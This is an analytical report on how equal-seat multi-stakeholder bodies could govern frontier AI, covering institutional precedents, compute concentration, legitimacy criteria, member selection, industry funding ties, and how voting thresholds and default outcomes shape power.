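# How Equal-Seat Multi-Stakeholder Bodies Perform When Governing Concentrated, High-Risk Technologies

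## What an equal-seat body is and how its performance can be judged

An equal-seat multi-stakeholder body is a board, council or assembly in which several groups make or advise on rules together, each with the same number of seats or the same total voting weight. The usual groups are government, industry, academia and civil society (such as campaign groups, charities and unions). Supporters hope that this equality will stop any one group from pushing a decision through alone, and that outsiders will accept the result more readily because someone like them took part. Most existing examples deal with forests, factories or internet addresses. The harder case is a technology that a few firms control and that could do catastrophic damage. The main example is now frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day.

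The term "multi-stakeholder" is broader than "equal-seat" and does not require equality. Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, define the form as two or more classes of actors who govern something they regard as a public matter, with procedural rules that spread authority among them. Their four classes are states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society, which allow eleven combinations of two or more. Academia has no class of its own. The definition does not specify how votes are divided, so an institution can qualify whether industry holds a quarter of the votes or nearly all of them.

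### Arrangements that resemble it

An open forum hosts discussion but makes no decisions. The UN Global Compact, which invites companies to sign up to principles of responsible business, is close to this. Mena and Palazzo (2012), in *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, class it as a learning platform where organisations exchange experience and signal commitment. They leave it out of their analysis because legitimacy only becomes pressing once a body tries to make rules.

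Expert panels are easier to mistake for equal-seat bodies, since the same professor might sit on either. A professor on an expert panel answers for their own judgement, while one who holds an academic seat on an equal-seat body represents a group, which can complain if it is misrepresented.

Intergovernmental organisations and industry associations do not meet Raymond and DeNardis's definition because each contains only one class of actor. Consultation makes the distinction less clear. In the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds to keep conflict stones off the market, companies and civil society organisations join the consultation rounds, but Mena and Palazzo point out that only governments take the decisions. Industry self-regulation can also make the distinction less clear. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its own members,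 often under a public regulator. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative began close to this model. An American paper industry association founded it after 1992, and in its early years it relied on companies to monitor themselves. By the time Mena and Palazzo wrote, it had an 18-member board in which social, economic and environmental interests had equal votes.

The boards closest to the equal-seat model have three groups instead of four. The Fair Labor Association, which tries to improve factory conditions, gives equal numbers of board seats to academics, companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The Ethical Trading Initiative does the same with unions, NGOs and companies. Neither board includes government, so both offer limited evidence about a body in which the state is one voter among equals.

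### Where the idea came from

The oldest ancestor of the equal-seat body is the International Labour Organization of 1919. The British delegate George Barnes presented it to the Paris peace conference as a scheme "embracing States, employers, and workmen", according to the minutes in the Office of the Historian's *Paris Peace Conf. 180.0201/4*. The Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)* contains the treaty text, which obliged each member state to choose its non-government delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations of employers and workers. The three sides have never had equal seats, because each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, which gives governments half the votes.

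A second wave followed the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Governments there agreed only on vague recommendations about forests, so NGOs and private firms launched the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies well-managed forests, and kept governments out of it. Its general assembly gives equal voting weight to a social, an economic and an environmental chamber, and splits each chamber equally between the global North and South. But Mena and Palazzo cite the political scientist Klaus Dingwerth's observation that these procedures do not always produce effectively equal decisions. The World Bank was using the multi-stakeholder label in the same period. CircleID, an internet policy site, quotes one of the Bank's initiatives, the World Commission on Dams, which called the process a "messy, loose-knit, exasperating cacophony" but still preferred it to the alternatives.

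Internet governance then made the vocabulary widely known. From 2003, when the UN's World Summit on the Information Society opened in Geneva, governments, companies and civil society argued over who should run the network, and ICANN, which coordinates domain names, became the standard example of the form. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* bases the democratic claim of such processes on one feature, the balanced inclusion of all affected viewpoints, and concedes that this is hard enough to achieve to justify general scepticism. By the end of the 2010s, ambitions for the form extended well beyond the internet. Scholte (2020), in *Multistakeholderism*, describes it as a major alternative, and sometimes a challenge, to intergovernmental handling of global risks.

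### What changes when a few firms hold a dangerous technology

The scarce input in frontier AI is computing capacity, or "compute". The research institute Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

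OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their capacity from cloud companies, so the firms that use AI chips are not the same as the firms that own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under 1 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide (Google DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million), so the order of the top firms is uncertain, but the number of firms is clearly small.

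Model counts show much the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models for 2025, of which industry alone produced 87 and academia alone produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together account for 42. The models were hand-picked, but a gap this large does not depend much on how the curators chose them.

Some evidence suggests that the leading firms' position is not secure. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* calls the market "highly oligopolistic" but finds that the number of developers offering the best available quality at some price point rose from two to eight in three years, and that most held that position for only a few months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, lagged the best closed models by four months in the first part of 2026. In hacking ability the lag was six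 to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI also notes that much AI compute is outside the top labs. So a few firms lead at any moment, but they may not be the same firms next year, and others can follow within months. A body that fixes its list of regulated companies at its founding could soon be regulating the wrong ones, and holding back a single model may delay the spread of its capabilities by only a few months.

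Concentration affects the body itself in two ways, the first of which is unequal access to knowledge. Developers released 80 of those 95 models without their training code, and Stanford HAI finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI can do and how it fails. An academic member may therefore have to ask an industry member for the facts, even though they have equal votes.

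The other is the power to leave. Voluntary standards rely on exclusion. A company that will not comply loses its certificate, and the scheme continues with the rest. The Forest Stewardship Council covered 131 million hectares in early 2011 and could survive losing a timber company. Going by Epoch AI's medians, OpenAI alone accounts for about 28% of the compute used by the five leading developers. If it left a voluntary body, more than a quarter of the activity the rules exist to govern would fall outside them, and the other four developers would have a competitive reason to follow. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* describes the general problem: "authority defines rules, but capability determines outcomes." It also rejects the idea of a unified private sector, which complicates any scheme that gives "industry" one block of seats.

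Bodies that govern high-risk technologies can't rely on learning from their mistakes, as older bodies did. Mena and Palazzo treat legitimacy as a process of constant improvement, and the history of forestry standards supports this view. NGOs attacked the Sustainable Forestry Initiative for years, it changed its structure, and after roughly a decade it nearly matched its rival on openness and fairness. A bad forestry standard can do harm during such a decade, but the organisation can still rewrite it, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model's files once strangers have copied them.

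Past practice gives little support for using equal-seat bodies to govern high-risk technologies. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with four earlier technologies. Multi-stakeholder governance had its greatest success with the internet, which posed no overt risk to human safety when it began. Nuclear technology did pose such a risk, and states made the decisions while private parties had little say. Vermeer concludes that an internet-style model may suit AI that poses minimal risks, while something closer to the nuclear regime may suit AI that threatens broad harm, is expensive to build and depends on physical assets that can be controlled.

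The closest precedent for a body with mixed membership comes from genetic engineering. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, about 140 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers, journalists and officials, agreed on safety restrictions that would allow recombinant DNA research to resume after a voluntary pause. Many observers consider this a success. However, it was a single meeting of people who mostly shared a profession, and consensus on later techniques has been weaker. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited in breach of existing rules.

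### Four tests

Legitimacy is the shared belief that a body has the authority and capacity to make rules for others. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided it into input and output legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation, because choices should derive from the authentic preferences of the people they bind. Output legitimacy comes from the capacity to solve problems that need a collective solution. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, also called procedural legitimacy, which concerns the process between input and output.

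Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge procedure by its accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. Many scholars assume that good results can make up for thin participation, and that broad participation can make up for poor results. Schmidt and Wood argue that good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, although bad procedure can discredit both. An equal-seat body that follows good procedure but produces no results has therefore earned very little legitimacy.

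Mena and Palazzo turned Scharpf's distinction between input and output legitimacy into seven criteria for multi-stakeholder initiatives. The input criteria are inclusion, procedural fairness, a consensual orientation and transparency. The output criteria are coverage (how many of the relevant firms the rules bind), efficacy (whether the rules fit the problem) and enforcement. Schmidt's three-way division would put fairness, consensus and transparency under procedure instead. Inclusion would belong partly to input and partly to procedure, because a participant can hold a seat without being heard.

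None of the seven criteria covers time. This omission matters little for timber, but AI developers replace their best models within months. This report therefore adds a fourth test, workability, which is whether the body makes decisions, makes them in time, and affects the firms by them. Coverage and enforcement fit better here than under output, because a body can enforce a bad rule on every firm.

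| Test | Question | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | Did the right people take part? | Seats for the groups that the decision affects most |
| Procedural legitimacy | Was the process open, fair and accountable? | Members without money or expertise can still change the outcome; outsiders can see how the body decided; someone can punish misconduct |
| Output legitimacy | Does the decision solve the problem? | A rule that fits the danger and creates no worse one |
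| Workability | Does the body decide, in time, with effect on the firms? | A ruling before the event it concerns, which binds every firm that matters and changes what they do |

Two cautions apply to the legitimacy tests. Mena and Palazzo derived their criteria from democratic theory, above all from Jürgen Habermas's idea that legitimate decisions come out of fair public argument, and left it to later research to measure whether bodies that meet the criteria win more acceptance. *Beyond Black and White* (2024) finds growing confusion in this literature between legitimacy as a fact about what people believe and legitimacy as a standard that a body ought to meet. Meeting the criteria is evidence of legitimacy only in the second sense.

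The tests can also conflict. In the 1990s, the talks on the Fair Labor Association's code of conduct included companies, NGOs, unions and universities. The participants could not agree on living wages or on freedom of association in China, and the unions and some of the NGOs walked out. Including more groups had made agreement harder, and the walkout then left the talks less inclusive.

An invented case shows how a body can do well on some criteria and fail on another. A country creates a council of sixteen members, four from each group, to rule on the release of powerful AI models. A developer gives notice that it will publish a new model's files in forty days. The default outcome, meaning what happens if the council reaches no decision by then, is that the release goes ahead. The council hears patient groups and biosecurity researchers, publishes every submission and lets its academic members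 run their own tests. On day seventy it votes thirteen to three to hold the model back, because the tests show that the model gives real help with making a pathogen. By then thousands of people have had the files for a month. The council passes on input and procedure but fails on workability, because its ruling, though correct, comes too late to stop the release.

Suppose the council then hands urgent cases to its chair and two engineers from industry. They stop the next dangerous model in four days and the developer obeys, so the council now meets the tests for workability and output. Civil society members learn of the ruling from the news, so they have little reason to regard it as their own. The same three people could also clear a dangerous model just as quickly, in which case the council would still be workable but its decision would be wrong.

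## How the groups are defined and the seats filled

Each group on the invented council had four seats, but the example did not specify who would fill them. Someone has to decide which groups exist, who may propose members, who chooses among the candidates, how long members serve and who pays them. A well-organised interest can gain influence through any of these decisions, even if every group has the same number of seats.

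### Drawing the categories

Many people fit several categories, or none. A consultant may work for an AI company one month and a ministry the next. An engineer at a frontier AI developer belongs to industry but may want stricter rules than their employer does. Small firms that build products on a large developer's model also belong to industry, but EU standards law groups them with consumers, workers and environmental interests as parties with a special right to representation.

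Civil society is harder still to define. Some campaigners want everyone to have access to powerful models and others want access restricted, and both groups could claim the same four seats. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Democratising AI* that these aims can conflict, because a public with real control over AI might choose restrictions that keep most people from helping to develop it.

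A dispute over Europe's AI standards shows how much can depend on how the groups are defined. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes the technical standards for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The first standard, on quality management, now has that status, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin. National standards organisations hold the votes in JTC 21 and no group has a fixed share of the places, so it is not an equal-seat body.

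CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to take part. Of these, 54 worked for corporations, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks and 13 for civil society. The group counted both corporations and consultancies as corporate interests, which made up 55% of the total. The count is incomplete, since the Commission put the total at more than 200 experts. It may also overrepresent people with a commercial reason to advertise their committee work, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias.

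The European Commission has given two different answers on whether most of the experts come from industry. In January 2025 it acknowledged to the campaigners that industry was still the majority, and defended this as a natural feature of technical work. Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions and opened an inquiry. The Commission told her it held no official statistics, but cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. By that count, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check them.

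Both counts could be roughly right. If the 24 consultants are not counted as corporate, corporations make up only 38% of the campaigners' list and everyone else makes up 62%. The Commission did not say how consultants were classified in the questionnaire, but many of them might choose the label "independent". On an equal-seat body, a consultant who qualifies as independent could take a seat meant for a critic of the industry.

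### Nominating and choosing

One option is to let each group pick its own members, which is close to the International Labour Organization's arrangement for employers and workers. Members chosen this way owe little to the government. But the strongest organisations within a group will usually decide whom it sends, so a large developer may speak for small firms that disagree with it.

JTC 21 goes further by letting participants more or less select themselves. An expert joins a national standards organisation, pays its fee and asks to join the delegation. A multinational can have staff do this in every country where it has an office. One of Corporate Europe Observatory's anonymous sources described an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft staff regularly led at least three national delegations, although the head of a delegation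 must present the position its national body has agreed.

Civil society groups can use the same route, but few do. Corporate Europe Observatory found that two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. The human rights organisation WITNESS joined through the British body in March 2026. WITNESS's *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) reports that the great majority of participants are still company representatives, because few public-interest organisations can spare the time and technical staff.

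A government that appoints the members can correct this imbalance, but the EU's expert group on AI ethics suggests that it may not want to. Internal documents showed that officials had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) got a seat only after one of its member unions gave one up. Government appointment also weakens independence from the state. If a government holds four of the council's sixteen seats and also appoints the academics and civil society members, it fills twelve of them.

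Elections give members a mandate that a minister can't withdraw. Brazil's internet committee uses them to fill its non-government seats. An election needs a list of voters, which is easy to draw up for universities or licensed companies. For civil society, somebody must decide which organisations count, and whether a union with a million members gets the same vote as a charity with six staff. If registration is cheap, an interested company could set up or sponsor enough friendly organisations to change the result.

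A nominating committee is a small panel that searches for candidates and interviews them. ICANN fills part of its board this way. The panel can check for conflicts of interest and find people no group would have put forward, but whoever appoints the panel has a good deal of influence over the board. Founders can also bypass selection. The founders of the NETmundial Initiative, an internet governance forum, set off a dispute when they reserved permanent seats for themselves.

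### Terms and pay

Short terms keep members from growing too close to the people they oversee, but they disadvantage newcomers more than companies. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to JTC 21's documents, while some other participants had worked on standards for twenty years. That delay would take up more than a third of a two-year term. A company can replace its member with a colleague who takes over the files and contacts and can use the same lawyers, but a small charity may have nobody else to send.

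Long service also brings advantages. When JTC 21 fell behind schedule in October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked it to form a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six delayed drafts. This was a reasonable way to save time, but it gave the drafting to people who could already afford to take part.

A member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it, so a single long term protects independence better than two short ones. People also change jobs, and the campaigners' search found six former long-time IBM employees and two people who had recently left Huawei for other organisations. An equal-seat body therefore needs rules on whether a member who changes employer keeps the seat and how soon a former company employee may represent somebody else.

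Who can accept a seat then depends on pay. JTC 21's experts typically cover their own travel and hotels, so in practice companies pay for their employees, while volunteers pay for themselves. The ETUC's representative described attending meetings and gathering members' comments as a full-time job. Unpaid seats on a council that judges AI models would therefore favor people with a sponsor to cover their time and expenses.

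### Why equal seats can hold unequal groups

Even a perfectly fair selection would leave the groups unequally able to organise. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $100 million a year each and save 50 million households $20 each. The households' total stake is $1 billion, twice that of the developers. If a campaign to shape the rule costs $5 million, any one developer would profit from paying for all of it. A household would spend at most $20, which would not change the outcome, and it would benefit anyway if others paid. So the households tend to do nothing, unless an organisation can compel them to contribute or offer them something that only members receive.

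Equal seats give the public representation, but they don't fund research or produce an agreed position. The handful of frontier AI developers can choose their members and agree on a position in a few phone calls, while civil society would need something closer to a campaign. Olson's argument that small groups organize more easily than large ones is weaker where firms are rivals, since a rule that hurts one developer may help another. It applies best to burdens that all developers share, such as a delay before every release.

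Four open letters from 2026 give some evidence of how scattered the other side is. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared them.

| Letter | Month | Organisers | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July | Employees of frontier AI companies, with support from two non-profits | 1,386 employees |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* | September | AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testers | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society representatives |
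| *Trust Needs Evidence* | October | Researchers at two American think tanks | 141 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* | October | MAP-AI, a project on participation in AI governance | 84 academics, civil society organisations and technical experts, mostly from the global majority |

All four groups of signatories wanted independent oversight of AI companies, and three wanted shared standards. But the organisers worked separately at about the same time, few people signed more than one letter, and the groups had different priorities. Pielemeier reads this as a serious lack of coordination. It also suggests that people who agree on the need for oversight would still struggle to agree on four representatives.

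The evidence is limited because Pielemeier gives no count of shared signatures and heads an organisation that co-leads MAP-AI. Some of the separation was also deliberate, since only company employees signed the first letter. The comparison supports the part of Olson's argument about diffuse groups but doesn't test whether the companies coordinate any better. The 1,386 employees complicate the part about diffuse groups too, because they asked the US government to help slow a race that their own employers were running.

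### Industry money in the other seats

Olson's households could act if someone else paid for their campaign, and so could academics and charities. If an AI company pays, members representing different groups may depend on the same funder.

The best-known count comes from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which recorded whether computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 professors whose funding could be traced, 77 had. The share was about 58% both for professors working on AI (48 of 83) and for those who had published on AI ethics (19 of 33). When student funding and past jobs were also counted, 32 of the 33 ethics authors had some financial link.

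These numbers measure how common contact with industry was at four elite universities. One small award at any point in a career was enough to count, so they don't show dependence on industry. A third of the ethics authors also had funding that Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't trace.

Newer work that counts papers instead of people gives lower figures. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined funding statements in papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% acknowledged industry money and 51% acknowledged public or non-profit money. The 10% is a minimum, since authors may leave funders out. It is compatible with the older count, because a professor with one company grant may write dozens of papers without company money.

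The most detailed recent evidence comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in leading journals for recent funding, employment or collaboration involving Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties in 49% of the papers, but readers could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie, but authors who had written three or more of the papers were likely to have one, and those who had written six or more almost always did.

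Nominating committees tend to look for well-known names. In a field like this one, a search for the four most prominent professors would probably fill the academic seats with people who have worked with the companies or taken their money. Even if they are all honest, those ties may influence which questions they think are worth asking. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why users share false news and scarce in research on how platforms behave, although they couldn't show that the money caused the difference.

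The evidence here on civil society consists of cases. At least nine academic and civil society members of the EU's ethics group came from institutions with funding ties to large technology companies, though this is weak evidence about the individuals themselves. Companies can also fund criticism. Oracle funded the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit that attacked Google, and Google objected to the group's work because of that funding.

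### Remedies and their costs

Conflict-of-interest rules are a remedy, but they can exclude companies whose expertise a body needs. The Commission decided against using its own expert-group rules for JTC 21 because they would shut out every company that provides AI systems. An equal-seat body can avoid that problem by applying strict rules only to the academic and civil society seats, since everyone knows whose interest an industry member represents.

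It is difficult to decide which financial ties should disqualify someone. Among Abdalla and Abdalla's 33 ethics authors, a ban on any past financial link would leave one eligible person, and a ban on direct company funding would leave 14. A ban covering only the last few years would probably leave more, but it would exclude some of the people who know the systems best. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls for tighter disclosure but accepts that working with companies can give academics data they could not get otherwise.

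Disclosure rules exclude nobody, but they work badly when people are trusted to report their own interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found ties behind 42% of the papers whose authors had declared no competing interests. They also compared journal editors' CVs with public records, which showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. A body that wants to know its members' interests would have to demand full CVs and client lists, and employ someone to check them. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21's consultants to name their clients. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but urged it to press standards bodies for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

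Public funding gives the weaker groups a source of money other than industry. The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests in standards work. Their average annual grants total about €4.2 million across all subjects, of which the ETUC receives €366,000. The funding has given them some influence, although none of the four has a vote. The small-business group chairs the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer group has experts in every working group. In October 2026 the Commission also proposed stronger duties on standards bodies to include civil society and academia (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*).

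A later majority can cut what a government funds. The European Environmental Bureau's *No evidence of a scandal* (2026) reports that in November 2026 members of a European Parliament scrutiny group recommended restricting funding for civil society, after an inquiry that had found no wrongdoing by the organisations it examined. The bureau is itself an environmental organisation with a stake in the outcome. A compulsory levy on developers would be less exposed to budget politics, but only if the companies had no say in who received the money. The tobacco industry's research council had distinguished scientific advisers, but according to Abdalla and Abdalla, lawyers usually decided on grants, and they refused projects that accepted that smoking was dangerous.

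Reserved seats for workers or users would bring in people who live with the technology. Unions have members, elections and dues, which partly solves Olson's problem of how large groups organize. But a union that mainly wants to protect jobs may have little to contribute on whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. Developers' employees know far more about that, but they depend on the company for their pay. Each reserved seat would also have to be taken from another group or make the body larger.

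When members are chosen by lot, no company or campaign can secure a seat by organising. Citizens drawn this way would start with little technical knowledge and rely heavily on whoever briefed them. Many people decline such invitations, so organisers have to correct for age, education and region. No group can recall a member who performs badly. A lottery among qualified academics avoids some of these problems. If four names were drawn at random from the authors whom Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied, there would be about a 39% chance that none had a known company tie. A panel of the field's most published authors would have almost no chance of being free of such ties. However, the draw could miss the few academics who have seen a company's data from the inside.

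## How voting rules and default outcomes turn seats into power

Two councils with identical members can give industry very different amounts of influence, depending on how many votes a decision needs and what happens if a proposal falls short. For example, a hypothetical council slightly larger than the earlier one has 20 seats, five each for government, industry, academia and civil society. Every member has one vote and nobody abstains.

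### What each threshold requires

| Rule | Votes needed | Groups needed if all vote as blocs | Outside votes industry needs to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Two-thirds | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Three-quarters | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Unanimity | 20 | 4 | 0 |

Bloc voting means that all members of a group vote the same way. Two groups together have ten votes, one short of a majority, so a simple majority takes three groups. Three groups have 15 votes, which is also enough for three-quarters. If the groups always voted as blocs, the founders' choice between requiring 11 votes and requiring 15 would not change which proposals passed.

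The voting threshold matters once groups split. Suppose industry's five members vote together and everyone else votes individually. Under simple majority, ten opponents can defeat a rule, so industry needs five allies to block one. It needs two allies under a two-thirds threshold and one under three-quarters. Under unanimity, any member can block a rule alone. Civil society could block rules in the same way, but only if its five members agreed, which Olson's argument suggests is harder for a large and scattered group.

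In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated the choice of voting threshold as a trade-off between external costs and decision costs. External costs are the losses a decision imposes on people who did not agree to it. They fall as the threshold rises and reach zero at unanimity, because nobody would consent to an uncompensated loss. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the threshold, steeply near unanimity, where each member can hold out for a concession. The best rule minimises the sum of the two, so it can vary with the kind of decision.

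A high voting threshold, such as unanimity, works well for a club that makes rules for its own members. It works less well for dangerous technology, because it protects people only where doing nothing is safe, and here a failure to decide can also harm people who never consented. Under a unanimity rule, one member can block 19 others from stopping a dangerous release, which protects the developer and leaves everyone else exposed to the risk.

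### Measuring power

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a measure of voting power in 1954. In their model, voters join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in random order. The voter whose arrival turns a losing side into a winning one is pivotal. A voter's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal.

Four groups can arrive in 24 orders. When three groups are needed, the third to arrive is pivotal, and each group comes third in six of the 24 orders, so each has an index of one quarter. Under unanimity the fourth is pivotal, and the index is again one quarter. The groups have equal power whatever the threshold, but a higher threshold makes it harder for the council to act. If each group is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, at least three support it in 5 of 16 possible combinations (31%),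 and all four support it in only one (6%).

The index is more informative when only industry votes as a bloc. There are then 16 players, one with five votes and 15 with one vote each, and industry is equally likely to arrive in any of the 16 positions. Under simple majority, it is pivotal when between six and ten members have arrived before it, which happens in five of the 16 positions. Voting as a bloc therefore raises industry's index from 25% to 31% without an extra seat, and leaves the other three groups with about 23% each. Two-thirds and three-quarters thresholds give the same result.

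The lawyer John Banzhaf devised an alternative that ignores order. It counts how often a voter could change the result by switching sides while everyone else's vote stayed the same. With four blocs, the other three can vote in eight combinations. Each bloc could change the result in three of those combinations when three blocs must agree, but in only one under unanimity.

In their basic form, both indices leave out what the voters want. An academic group that nearly always agrees with government will rarely be pivotal in practice, whatever its index score. The political scientists George Tsebelis and Geoffrey Garrett objected to this omission in studies of the European Union in the 1990s, and to ignoring who controls the agenda.

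Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) starts with the actors who must all agree before the status quo can change. The more of them there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes they will all accept. Adding a veto player whose views fall between those of the existing ones makes no difference. On the 20-seat council with bloc voting, if three of the four groups must agree, no single group is a veto player, although any two can block a change together. Under unanimity, all four are veto players, and very little can pass if industry wants no delay before releases while civil society wants a year. Whether this is good depends on the status quo that the vetoes protect.

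### What happens when nobody wins

Suppose a developer wants to release a dangerous model. The evidence is imperfect, so each of the three groups outside industry votes to stop it with probability 0.8. Industry votes to stop it with probability 0.2. Each group votes as a bloc, independently of the others, and a decision needs the votes of three of the four groups.

If release is the default outcome, the council has to vote to stop the model. The probability that all three outside groups vote to stop it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and industry's vote then makes no difference. The probability that exactly two of them vote to stop it (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384) and industry joins them (0.2) is 0.077. The council therefore stops the model with a probability of 0.59.

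If the default is to hold the model back, the council has to vote to release it. All three outside groups wrongly vote to release it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Exactly two do so with probability 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096, and industry joins them with probability 0.8, which again adds 0.077. The council therefore releases the model with probability 0.085 and stops it with probability of about 0.92.

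Unanimity makes the gap far wider. If the model is released by default, all four groups must vote to stop it, and the probability of that is 0.512 × 0.2 = 0.10. If it is held back by default, all four must vote to release it, and the probability is 0.008 × 0.8 = 0.006.

A cautious default can block a safe model. Suppose each outside group favours releasing the model with probability 0.8 and industry does with probability 0.95. If release is the default, the council wrongly stops the model only when at least three groups vote to stop it, which has probability 0.008 + 0.096 × 0.05 = 0.013. If holding back is the default, at least three groups must approve release, which has probability 0.512 + 0.384 × 0.95 = 0.88. Under unanimity, the probability of wrongly stopping the model falls to 0.008 × 0.05 = 0.0004 if release is the default, and the probability of approving it falls to 0.512 × 0.95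 = 0.49 if holding back is the default.

| Correct outcome | Rule | Default: release | Default: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model stopped | Three groups | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Dangerous model stopped | Unanimity | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Safe model released | Three groups | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Safe model released | Unanimity | about 1 | 0.49 |

The members, their judgement and their seats are the same in every row. The better default depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 applications concern dangerous models. With the three-group rule, changing the default from release to holding back would stop about 33 more dangerous models and hold back about 1,090 more safe ones. The change is worth making if one dangerous release does more harm than holding back about 33 safe models. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, that condition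 seems easy to meet. Then requiring unanimity would stop only about eight more dangerous models and hold back almost 3,900 more safe ones. Developers who lost half their safe releases would also have a strong reason to leave the council, if they could.

The default and the threshold are partly interchangeable. Requiring three groups to approve a release is the same as allowing any two to block it. If developers won't accept a rule that holds models back by default, founders could keep release as the default and let any two groups block it, and the figures would again be 0.92 and 0.88. Either way, the council needs the legal power to delay a launch, because without it release is the default regardless of what the charter says.

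### Who writes the proposal

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how a default can also give power to whoever writes the proposal. In their model, officials propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject, and a fixed default applies if they reject it. The worse the default is for the voters, the further the officials can move the budget towards their own preference.

Suppose the council must decide how many days of testing a model needs before release. The member with the deciding vote wants 60 days, and dislikes a day too many as much as a day too few. An industry chair wants as few days as possible and may put one proposal to the vote, without amendments. If the default is 60 days, the chair can't get a shorter period. If the default is 110 days, the member will accept as few as 10, so the chair proposes 10 and wins. The stricter default therefore leads to a much weaker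 rule. If a civil society chair wanted the longest possible delay and the default were immediate release, the member would accept up to 120 days, so the chair would propose 120.

Therefore, if industry controls the agenda and the council can attach conditions to a release, holding models back by default protects the public less than it appears to in the table. Letting members propose amendments from the floor would remove most of the chair's advantage.

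### When votes are not independent

The calculations assume that each group decides independently. They may not, given the industry ties among academics described above and the groups' reliance on the same evidence. Two extreme cases show how much independence matters for the dangerous model when three groups are needed.

| Voting pattern | Stopped if release is the default | Stopped if holding back is the default |
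|---|---|---|
| All groups independent | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| The three outside groups always vote together | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Academia always follows industry | 0.19 | 0.71 |

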